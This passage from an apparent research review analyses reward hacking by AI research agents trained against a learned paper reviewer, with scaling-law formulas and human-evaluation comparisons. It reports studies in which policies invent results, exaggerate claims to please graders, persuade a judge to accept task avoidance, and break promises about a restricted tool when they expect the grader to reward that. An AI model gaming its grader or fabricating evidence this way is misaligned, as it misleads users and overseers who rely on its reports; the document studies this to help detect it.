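| Evidence framing: more or less emphasis on favourable comparisons | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Novelty stance: assertive or cautious claims | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Scope: broad framing or framing tied to the tested settings | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Contributions: explicitly signposted or part of the narrative | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
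| Technical register: formal or plain | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Vocabulary and syntax: sophisticated or simple | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

Evidence framing and novelty stance had the largest effects. Changing the evidence framing from negative to positive raised the chance of a score of 6 or more (at least a weak accept) by 13 percentage points. For novelty stance, the increase was 12 points. Fancier vocabulary made almost no difference, so the reviewers responded to particular kinds of emphasis rather than to impressive language in general.

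Cautious wording about novelty and scope lowered scores more than confident wording raised them. This is an unfortunate incentive for a research agent, since it is often right to limit a claim to the tested settings. The reviewers also scored the science partly on its wording, since evidence framing and novelty stance changed the scores for soundness and contribution more than the score for presentation.

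The reviewers can be partly defended, because clear writing is a legitimate part of a good paper and emphasising a comparison may help a reader notice real evidence. The rewriting models may also have changed the meaning in places, since automatic checks protected citations, labels, code and similar elements, but only the instructions protected the scientific content. Still, both versions were supposed to report the same values, and a reviewer that reads the whole paper should find them in either one.

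### When rewriting stopped helping

Li and colleagues also combined all six positive changes in one rewrite. Opus 4.8's rewrites raised scores by an average of 0.29 points under the standard prompt and 0.46 under the strict one. GPT-5.5's rewrites, made with the same instructions, raised them by only 0.02 and 0.05.

Repeated rewriting gave diminishing returns. A second round raised Opus 4.8's total gain to 0.41 under the standard prompt and 0.62 under the strict one, and a third added little. The average gain was slightly smaller when the rewriting model saw a review before its second attempt than when it did not.

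Training could raise scores past this plateau. The repeated rewrites all used the same instructions, and no step kept the best-scoring versions. Training on review scores selects for higher scores in every round, so a policy could find features that nobody had thought to put in a prompt.

Under the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 scored papers an average of 0.22 points lower after rewriting, across the twelve kinds of single-aspect rewrite. Papers with high original scores also tended to lose points. When a reviewer had given the original between 8 and 10, even positive evidence framing lowered the score by 0.19 on average, whereas it raised the score by 1.05 for papers that started between 1 and 3. Some of this is expected from noisy scores, because an unusually high or low first score tends to be followed by one closer to the average. The human ratings of the papers did not show the same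 pattern.

Training compares the policy's drafts with each other, so the incentive to use positive wording can remain even when rewrites score below the original. Sonnet 5 generally gave rewrites lower scores but still tended to prefer the positive versions for evidence, novelty and scope. The strict prompt instructed reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed their scientific assessment. It also lowered scores, by an average of 1.36 points, but did not consistently reduce the effect of the wording.

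### From the reviewer's preferences to the policy's habits

The rhetoric experiment shows what reviewers reward but not what a trained policy has learned, because the rewriting models followed instructions and were never trained on the scores. The five reviewers also did not include CycleReviewer.

Wording alone can raise a paper's score as much as CycleResearcher's preference stage did. Framing evidence positively added 0.29 points, while the whole preference stage added 0.24 to the 12B model's score. The two figures come from different reviewers and papers, so they show only that wording could plausibly explain the gain from training.

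A policy could learn this preference from scores alone. Suppose CycleReviewer shared the preference, and that of two CycleResearcher drafts differing only in how they framed the evidence, it scored the more emphatic one 0.59 points higher on average. If each score also had an independent random error of 0.9 points, as estimated earlier, the more emphatic draft would score higher in about 68 percent of such pairs. Over hundreds of pairs, training would still push the policy towards emphatic framing.

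CycleResearcher can also invent more favourable results, whereas the rewriting models could only make existing results look better.

A second AI reviewer might not reveal that a policy had learned this kind of emphasis, because all five reviewers tended to prefer the same directions for evidence and novelty. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* that passing an automated review does not establish that a research claim is valid.

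### Learning what the grader wants

A policy that writes emphatic papers may have acquired a fixed habit because emphatic drafts earned more reward, or it may have learned to work out what its grader (the model or program that scores its output) rewards and then write that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

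If the grader changes, a policy that writes emphatically out of habit would keep doing so until new training removed the habit, whereas a reward-seeking policy might change its style as soon as it predicted that the grader rewards something else. The reward-seeking policy could also behave well in tests only because it predicted that the tests would reward good behaviour.

Reward hacking does not require reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can exploit a grader through a narrow learned habit, without ever reasoning about how it is scored. The policy that wrote placeholders may have done this.

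Researchers measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader and observing whether its behaviour changed to match. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt might have made a capable model suspect a test, so they instead fine-tuned the model on invented articles and textbooks that presented the preference as a fact.

In one version, the documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to write loops in Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. A second copy of the model trained on documents with the two preferences reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies write list comprehensions:

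$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate when the grader prefers them} - \text{rate when the users prefer them}$$

If the first copy uses list comprehensions 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Both sets of documents discuss both styles, so the gap cannot come from making one style more familiar. The method also worked on models that the researchers had trained to please users, graders or company leaders. On short Python tasks, each model's behaviour most strongly followed the preferences of the group it had learned to please.

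The main experiment used several checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader more strongly, while their responses to other groups changed little. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others.

A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often the model broke its promise:

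| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. Testing only with a grader that rewarded honesty would have made the late checkpoint look like the better-behaved model.

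These results make it plausible that a research agent could learn to serve its reviewer rather than its users, but they are not direct evidence about paper writing. The o3 run trained a strong reasoning model on other tasks, without a learned peer reviewer. CycleResearcher's preference stage was short, and the model never saw its reviews or scores, so it had less opportunity to learn about the reviewer itself and more likely learned simple habits. A developer could test this by applying the same method to CycleResearcher before and after preference training, first with documents in which reviewers prefer assertive claims and users prefer cautious ones, then with those preferences swapped.

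### Comparing CycleResearcher's papers before and after

For CycleResearcher, the most useful missing evidence is a comparison of the text of its papers before and after the preference stage. The ablation by Weng and colleagues compares scores and acceptance rates, which would rise under all three explanations. It describes the writing of only the failed version, the one without the likelihood term.

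Such a comparison would start with the 12B model after the first stage and the same model after full training. Both versions would write papers from the reference lists of the 802 test papers in Research-14k. Some changes would be easy to measure, such as those in paper length, the share of papers that claim a state-of-the-art result, the size of the claimed improvements and the number of cautious phrases. Larger claimed improvements after training would show that the model had learned to claim more, since no experiment could have produced them.

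Better planning would be harder to detect. Experts could compare only the motivation and method sections, rewritten in a common style, without knowing which version of the model had produced them. If they preferred the plans from the later version, the preference stage would have improved something besides the wording and the invented results. Someone would still have to run the experiments to find out whether the methods worked better.

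## What research on reward-model overoptimization predicts

Weng and colleagues tracked CycleReviewer's scores during training but had no independent measure of quality to compare them with. Other researchers have made this comparison for shorter texts, usually with a stronger model's scores in place of human judgment. In many of these experiments, the reward used in training (the proxy reward) keeps rising while the independent measure (the gold reward) peaks and then falls. How soon the peak comes depends on the reward model, its training data and how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

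### Tracking two scores at once

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true measure of quality, because using human judgments would have required thousands of new ones at each stage of training. This gold model compared pairs of answers to everyday instructions. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

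They measured how far each policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. With the starting policy's average gold reward set to 0, two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Each method has its own α and β. The early gain depends mostly on α, while β determines how quickly the gain wears off. The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β and its height is α²/4β. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance.

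Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe limit in nats for one method can't serve as a limit for the other. An example with invented constants shows how large the difference can be. If best-of-n has α = 1 and β = 0.25, its gold reward peaks at 4 nats with a gain of 1.0 (in standard deviations of the gold score), and the gain falls back to zero at 16 nats. If reinforcement learning has α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, its gold reward peaks at about 55 nats with a gain of 1.5, and the gain falls back to zero at about 400 nats. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score.

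For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n:

$$D_{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To derive this, let u be the share of the policy's possible drafts that a given draft outscores. A single random draft is equally likely to have any u from 0 to 1, whereas the best of n has probability density nuⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of that density is the KL divergence. Using the invented constants above, the formula gives:

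| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 2.93 | 1.71 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Best-of-n sampling stays close to the starting policy even when n is large. Weng and colleagues also tried it on CycleResearcher with up to 100 papers, which gives a KL divergence from the starting policy of at most 3.6 nats. The divergence is lower if some papers tie, as they can when the score averages a few whole-number ratings.

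Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000. The formula describes averages over many questions, and results for single questions are much noisier. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, it was a sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than "A sponge" but a gold score of −0.34.

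### What changes the height of the peak

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. As the proxy reward model grew, β fell smoothly and the gold reward reached a higher peak. This is encouraging for CycleReviewer, which has 123 billion parameters and is at least as large as any policy trained on it.

The amount of training data is less encouraging for CycleReviewer. Proxies of every size performed close to chance with fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, and improved steadily with more. Repeating the same comparisons four times didn't change the gold score, but using four times as many different comparisons raised it substantially. CycleReviewer trained for 12 passes over 4,189 papers. The 2,000 threshold doesn't apply directly, because a set of written reviews contains more information than one comparison and CycleReviewer started from a much more capable model. But new papers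 would probably have made it more robust than the extra passes did.

Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and found that size had surprisingly little effect on overoptimization. The larger policy gained less because it started from a better position, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

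Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty. At a given divergence, policies trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores. The penalty affected the gold reward much as stopping early would have. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds for paper writing and training stops soon enough, CycleResearcher's lack of a KL penalty matters less than it might seem. Its small learning rate and single pass through each round's pairs may already have much the same effect as a penalty.

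### How a higher score divides between quality and error

A simple model explains why the gold reward grows more slowly than the proxy. Suppose each draft's score is its quality plus a reviewer error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_q and σ_e. If a draft scores s points above average, its expected quality is above average by:

$$E[q \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

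With the earlier rough standard deviations of 0.3 points for quality and 0.9 for reviewer error, the fraction is 0.09/0.90, or one tenth. A draft that scores one point above average is then 0.1 points better, and the other 0.9 points are error. If the errors also had a standard deviation of 0.3, half of the gain would be real. One tenth may be too pessimistic, since errors shared by all drafts on a topic cancel when those drafts are compared with each other.

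In this model, more selection always improves quality. The best of 10 drafts scores 1.54 standard deviations above average and the best of 100 scores 2.51, so going from 10 drafts to 100 raises both the quality gain and the error by 63 percent.

True reward falls during training only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. Once answers are longer than any in that data, extra text stops helping, but the reward model still gives it a higher score. They think such failures outside the training data explain most of β, the coefficient on the term that lowers true reward.

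### Training directly on preference pairs

Unlike the models in the experiments above, CycleResearcher learns from preference pairs without explicitly maximising a reward. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether such methods also overoptimise. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on a fixed set of human preference pairs for summarising Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human ones.

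With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted well when the win rate replaced the gold reward. Models allowed to move far from their starting point often performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization.

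Length was part of the problem, because DPO tends to amplify any preference for longer answers in its training pairs. When Rafailov and colleagues tried correcting for length, the win rate still fell at high KL divergence, so the models must have been exploiting other features. Length alone was a better predictor of which outputs training had made more probable for smaller models and for models held close to their starting point. The researchers suggest that a model with limited room to change relies on simple features first.

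If CycleReviewer scores longer papers higher, SimPO's length normalisation won't correct that bias, because it doesn't change which draft is marked as better.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to outputs that appear in none of the preference pairs. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the reverse. A policy that splits its probability equally between those two minimises the DPO loss, but so does a policy that always writes the third response, which nobody has judged.

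A likelihood term, like the one in CycleResearcher's loss, is a partial remedy. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) consider a single comparison in which response a beats response b, while a third response, c, is the worst but doesn't appear in the data. DPO drives the probability of b to zero but doesn't determine how the remaining probability is split between a and c. Adding a term that rewards the likelihood of a moves all the probability to a. They prove that DPO with such a term amounts to choosing the best policy under a pessimistic estimate of the reward. The resulting policy performs nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well, and the gap shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.

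The proof uses DPO's reference model to convert between rewards and policies, so it doesn't cover SimPO. The reasoning about unseen responses still applies to SimPO. When Weng and colleagues removed the likelihood term, the policy began to write repetitive, faulty text, which fits that reasoning.

Even a proof for SimPO would cover only the preferences behind the labels, and CycleResearcher's labels reflect CycleReviewer's preferences. The likelihood term should therefore keep the policy from collapsing into unreviewed text, but it is unlikely to stop the policy from exploiting CycleReviewer.

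### Repeating the rounds

CycleResearcher's training uses new pairs each round, which these experiments did not. But most of the benefit researchers have found in repeated rounds comes from retraining the reward model, and CycleResearcher's reward model, CycleReviewer, stays fixed.

Gao and colleagues derived what retraining could add. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal steps, with a new reward model for each step, and α and β stay constant, the total gold reward is:

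$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln \frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

The gain in gold reward is βd ln k. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, three rounds (k = 3) would raise the gold reward at d = 7.4 from 1.5 to 3.1. If the reward model never changes, k remains 1 and the gain is zero, however many rounds of preference training the policy goes through.

Collecting new labels each round can reduce overoptimization, but the gains shrink. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with small models, each time using a gold model to label the current policy's answers. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but improvements levelled off after about three rounds and some overoptimization remained. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once divergence passed about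 200 nats, whereas by the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergence.

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, training each new reward model on the data from every round so far worked best. Restarting the policy from its original fine-tuned version each round also helped. When they continued from the latest policy, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, even with a better reward model. CycleResearcher makes the less favourable choice in both respects, since it keeps its old reviewer and continues from its latest policy.

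### How much optimization the data support

A reward model trained on more data should tolerate more optimization, but the scaling laws of 2022 did not include a formula for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one for an idealised case. If the gold rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of K is at most:

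$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here p is the fraction of all responses that are possible answers to a given prompt. While K is smaller than the logarithm, moving the policy further can still improve it. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data can't support further gains, and more optimization risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

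Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The highest gold reward that best-of-n reached grew roughly with the square root of ln M, though ln M itself fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. The trend held even when label noise reversed about a third of the comparisons. The researchers did not train a policy or use human preferences.

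As a rough illustration, if each of CycleReviewer's 4,189 training papers counts as one comparison and p is 1, the most generous value, the logarithm is about 9, so gains should stop by 9 nats. About 24 independent changes the size of the earlier 0.37-nat example, in which a policy claimed state-of-the-art results more often, would reach that limit.

The 9-nat figure is not a real limit for CycleReviewer, because the theory assumes that the quality of one response gives no information about another's, whereas a reviewer model can generalize from one paper to another. The slow growth of the maximum gain is more likely to hold for CycleReviewer. In this calculation, ten times as many papers would raise the maximum gain by only 12 percent.

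### Rare drafts with extreme scores

Overoptimization also depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. With such errors, a policy can in theory reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in quality. It writes almost exactly as before, but occasionally produces an output that the reward model enormously overrates. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty lets real quality keep growing.

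Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, and both appeared to be light-tailed, but the researchers doubt that errors are independent of quality. CycleReviewer's scores are capped at 10, so its reward is bounded, which rules out the catastrophic case.

A policy can still exploit the reviewer when the reward is bounded. Suppose one in 10,000 of the initial policy's drafts has a feature that makes the reviewer give it 10, while the average draft scores 5. A policy that always writes such drafts gains 5 points, and its KL divergence from the initial policy is ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats. A penalty of 0.1 points per nat removes only 0.9 of those points. The penalty would have to exceed 0.54 points per nat to outweigh the gain, and a penalty that strong would also suppress many useful changes.

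### Judges that write before they score

Most of the reward models above output only a number. CycleReviewer writes a full review before giving a score, which makes it more like the judges in recent experiments, some of which reason in text before giving a verdict.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used a training loop similar to CycleResearcher's. A policy wrote two stories for each prompt, a judge chose one, and DPO trained the policy on the pair. The gold model, trained on Reddit votes, agreed with them 79 percent of the time on unseen stories. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed test than judges that gave only a verdict. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached higher peak ratings from the gold model.

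Accuracy could be misleading even between versions of the same judge. A version with 79.2 percent accuracy trained a better policy than a version from later in training with 82.3 percent. Larger judges generally helped, including judges larger than the policy.

The comparison of the two kinds of judge is weakened by their different training methods and by the choice of gold model, which was itself a verdict-only judge and may have favoured policies trained with that kind of judge. When Raychev and colleagues had another model compare the stories, it preferred those from the verdict-only policies in only 42 of 80 cases. High ratings also did not guarantee variety. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the top-rated version of a policy began with the same line.

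In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), policies trained with non-reasoning judges showed the familiar pattern of overoptimization. They earned near-perfect scores from their own judge while their scores from the gold model, GPT-OSS-120B, fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. With reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, which at first seemed to contradict the pattern.

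When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the policy they examined most closely had learned to avoid the task and persuade the judge that this was the right response. The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1 in a public benchmark. The successful reasoning judges had been trained to copy the gold model's reasoning, while judges trained without that reasoning produced the usual fall in the gold score. A likely explanation is that the successful judges inherited the gold model's blind spots. A rising score from a stronger model therefore does not rule out reward hacking, even when that model supplied none of the reward.

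CycleReviewer learned by imitating human reviews, so neither experiment matches it exactly. Even so, the experiments suggest that a developer shouldn't choose a reviewer model only by its accuracy on human-written papers. ReviewRL ranks those papers better than the smaller CycleReviewer does, but training against it might still produce a worse writer.

### Evidence that the judge cannot check

CycleResearcher's invented results create a different problem, because CycleReviewer can't check them. Wang (2026) studied a small version of this situation in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* Policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters answered school mathematics problems, and a judge without an answer key rewarded the solutions it rated correct.

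The smaller policy's results varied with the judge:

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 62% to 100% | 33% to 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% to 91% | 33% to 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% to 58% | 33% to 33% |

Each entry gives the value before training and after 150 steps. There was no clear early improvement like the one in the 2022 curves. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, while the smaller policy showed no detectable gain. Judges that were initially better at separating right from wrong answers were generally fooled less. But even the strongest judge accepted a fluent solution whose only error was in the final sum.

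A careful reader can check a sum in a manuscript but can't tell from it whether an experiment took place. The research questions and methods in CycleResearcher's papers may therefore improve and later deteriorate, as in the scaling laws, without the reward ever making the reported results more truthful.

### From short answers to whole papers

The experiments above used short answers, summaries and stories, whereas CycleResearcher's papers average tens of thousands of tokens. Changes too small to notice in any one sentence can add up to hundreds of nats over a paper, so a threshold such as 200 nats can't be applied directly to CycleResearcher. The curve may have the same shape for papers, but researchers would have to measure where it peaks.

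There is also no gold model of paper quality. Researchers could copy the 2022 design by treating a strong reviewer model as gold and fitting weaker ones to its scores. That would show how a policy exploits the differences between two models, but not how it exploits the errors they share. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own work similarly leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. This mismatch is probably large for peer reviews.

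### Predictions for a study of CycleResearcher

The research supports several predictions about CycleResearcher that a study could test with held-out human reviewers:

| Experiment | Predicted result | Evidence against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Continue training for many more rounds against the same CycleReviewer | Human scores level off or fall while CycleReviewer's keep rising | Both scores keep rising together |
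| Retrain CycleReviewer on human reviews of the policy's new papers, and restart the policy each round | The two scores stay closer together, with smaller benefits after about three rounds | The gap is as wide as with a fixed reviewer |
| Add a KL penalty and compare policies at equal KL divergence | Human scores are no better | Human scores are higher with the penalty |
| Train one policy on each of several reviewer models | The most accurate reviewer on human papers does not always train the best policy | The two rankings agree |
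| Run the proposed experiments from papers written before and after training | Claimed improvements may grow, but measured ones do not | Measured improvements grow by a similar amount |

The effect of the amount of review data is harder to test. Under Aouad and colleagues' formula, doubling the training set from 2,000 to 4,000 papers would raise the maximum gain by only about 4 percent, even with p set to 1. Going from 200 to 20,000 papers would raise it by about a third, so a study would need to cover a range at least that wide.

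Detecting small changes in human scores would also take many reviews. If the scores of individual papers have a standard deviation of one point, a study needs about 1,600 papers from each version of the policy to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points. Detecting a difference of 0.3 points would take about 175. Using the same reference lists for both versions would reduce these numbers, because differences between topics would partly cancel.

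## Tests with reviewers and human experts outside the training loop

Weng and colleagues tested CycleResearcher with a second reviewer model and three human experts, neither of which had supplied any of its reward. The second model gave almost the same scores as CycleReviewer, while the experts gave much lower ones. Goel, Hazra and colleagues ran a larger human study on a model that writes research plans (*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, 2025). They also tracked a stronger judge's scores during training.

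### A second reviewer model

To look for reward hacking, Weng and colleagues trained another reviewer on the test split of Review-5k, about 780 papers that CycleReviewer had not seen in training. They started from the same base model, Mistral-Large-2, and compared the two reviewers' scores for the 12B CycleResearcher:

| Reviewer | Average of lowest scores | Average of highest scores | Average score | Acceptance rate |
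|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer | 3.52 | 6.72 | 5.36 | 31.07% |
| Second reviewer | 3.38 | 6.65 | 5.29 | 28.65% |

The paper's text gives the gap in average score as 0.14 points, but the averages in its table differ by only 0.07. The 0.14 figure matches the gap between the lowest scores. The acceptance rates differ by 2.4 percentage points, or by 6.5 if CycleReviewer's true rate was the 35.13 percent in the main results.

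Weng and colleagues infer that CycleResearcher has learned "genuine research capabilities", but say the small drop needs further study. The test is good evidence against one kind of reward hacking, in which the policy relies on quirks that CycleReviewer picked up from its particular training papers. A reviewer trained on different papers should have scored such a policy much lower.

However, the test has no baseline, because the published comparison covers only the fully trained policy. Preference training raised the policy's average score from CycleReviewer from 5.12 to 5.36. About 70 percent of that gain carried over to the second reviewer if it would also have scored the earlier version at 5.12, but almost none did if it would have scored that version at 5.27.

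Even a gain that carries over may come from errors that both reviewers make. Suppose both would have given the earlier version 5.12, so that preference training gained 0.24 points from CycleReviewer and 0.17 from the second reviewer. Let q be the part of the gain that reflects better papers, e the part that reflects CycleReviewer's errors, and ρ the share of e that the second reviewer also awards:

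$$q + e = 0.24 \qquad\qquad q + \rho e = 0.17$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives e = 0.07/(1 − ρ). If the reviewers share no errors, e is 0.07 and the papers' real improvement is 0.17 points. The real improvement falls to 0.10 points if the reviewers share half their errors, and to zero if they share 71 percent.

The two reviewers probably share many errors, because they have the same base model and learned from reviews of the same conference in the same year. Any difference in file format between accepted and rejected papers would have affected both.

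### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Using an outside reviewer with a different base model would help less than one might expect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the errors that language-model judges share when they choose the better of two responses. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider, and more accurate judges did not necessarily make more independent errors.

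The provider seems to matter more when a model judges another model's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used questions with known answers and found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider or family. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. The 12B CycleResearcher and both of its reviewers started from Mistral models, so a similar effect is possible, although a research paper has no single correct answer.

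Models can also agree closely with each other even when they agree poorly with people. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained five reward models, each to predict how one judge would rank research ideas. Three of the judges were language models and two were PhD researchers. The reward model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings ordered 91 percent of pairs of ideas the same way as Gemini 3.7 Flash, but it matched the two researchers on only 54 and 46 percent of pairs, about as often as random guessing would. A reward model trained on either researcher's ratings matched the other researcher about 75 percent of the time.

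Part of this difference may come from the rating method, because the language models added up seven scores while the researchers gave one overall rating. Two researchers are also too few to represent researchers in general. Still, a developer who had checked the Haiku-based reward model only against Gemini would have thought it excellent.

### A reviewer built on another model

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) provides a small test of CycleResearcher with a reviewer from a different model family. The 14-billion-parameter DeepReviewer, built on Microsoft's Phi-4, scored publicly available papers by several systems. Six papers by the 12B CycleResearcher averaged 3.92, with scores from 3.00 to 5.00. Ten papers by the first version of the AI Scientist averaged 3.30.

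CycleResearcher still scored higher, but its lead was 0.6 points, compared with 1.05 when CycleReviewer was the judge. Scores were lower under DeepReviewer, but this alone does not show that CycleReviewer was too generous, since the two models may be calibrated differently. The six public papers may also be unrepresentative, because developers often publish their best examples. DeepReviewer is not fully independent of CycleReviewer, because some of the same researchers built both, and both were trained on conference reviews.

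The same project also found that DeepReviewer could miss invented content. One of its researchers examined the text, results and code of six generated papers on each of three topics and chose the best paper on each. On one topic, the chosen paper scored 6, while others scored 6.25 and 6.50. The team read the higher-scoring papers and found more hallucinated numbers and claims in them than in the chosen one.

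### Three human experts

For the human test, Weng and colleagues recruited three researchers in natural language processing who had reviewed for leading conferences. Over one week, each rated 20 papers on topics close to their own interests, ten by the 12B CycleResearcher and ten by the AI Scientist. They saw only the main text, in a common format and without author information. They followed the ICLR 2024 guidelines and were told to look critically for flaws in the experiments.

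| Papers | Overall (1–10) | Soundness (1–4) | Presentation (1–4) | Contribution (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleResearcher | 4.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| AI Scientist | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

ICLR's reviewers gave the conference's 2024 submissions an average score of 5.54 and its accepted papers an average of 6.44. The experts' scores therefore put CycleResearcher's papers above the AI Scientist's but below the average submission.

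The comparison favoured CycleResearcher in one respect, because it had generated 100 drafts for each paper and kept the one that CycleReviewer scored highest. The AI Scientist started from 50 ideas and refined its papers three times, but CycleReviewer did not choose among them. Some of CycleResearcher's 1.2-point lead may come from this selection rather than from better writing.

Like CycleReviewer, the experts gave CycleResearcher the higher score for soundness despite its invented results. Replacing a reviewer model with people who only read the paper therefore does not solve the problem of fabricated evidence.

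### CycleReviewer's scores against the experts' scores

Selecting the best of 100 drafts raised CycleReviewer's average score from 5.36 to 7.02. The average of its lowest scores rose from 3.52 to 6.01, and the average of its highest scores rose from 6.72 to 8.02. Weng and colleagues take these gains to mean that generating more drafts yields better papers. CycleReviewer scored the selected papers 1.3 points above accepted conference papers, but the experts rated them 0.7 points below the average submission.

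Weng and colleagues do not compare the two sets of scores directly. The last column here is a new calculation from their averages:

| Papers | CycleReviewer | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 | +2.2 |
| AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 | +0.7 |
| Accepted papers | 5.69 | 6.44 | −0.8 |

CycleReviewer scored both kinds of machine-written paper higher than the experts did, but the gap was about three times as large for CycleResearcher's papers. The figures for accepted papers are only a rough guide, because the two averages cover different sets of papers and acceptance depended partly on the human scores.

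Overoptimization would produce this pattern, because CycleReviewer's scores were used to train CycleResearcher and then to select its best drafts, while the AI Scientist's papers went through neither step. If the three experts were stricter than CycleReviewer by a fixed amount, both differences would grow equally, so a fixed difference in strictness cannot explain the extra 1.5 points.

Selection alone could account for most of the extra. The best of 100 drafts should score about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, as noted earlier, so a rise of 1.66 points implies that CycleReviewer's scores for drafts on one topic have a standard deviation of about 0.66. If the drafts' real quality has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, as in the earlier examples, about a fifth of the rise, or 0.34 points, would be better quality and the other 1.3 points would be reviewer error. The 0.66 is lower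 than the earlier estimate of 0.9 for CycleReviewer's error alone, which suggests that drafts on one topic do share some of its errors.

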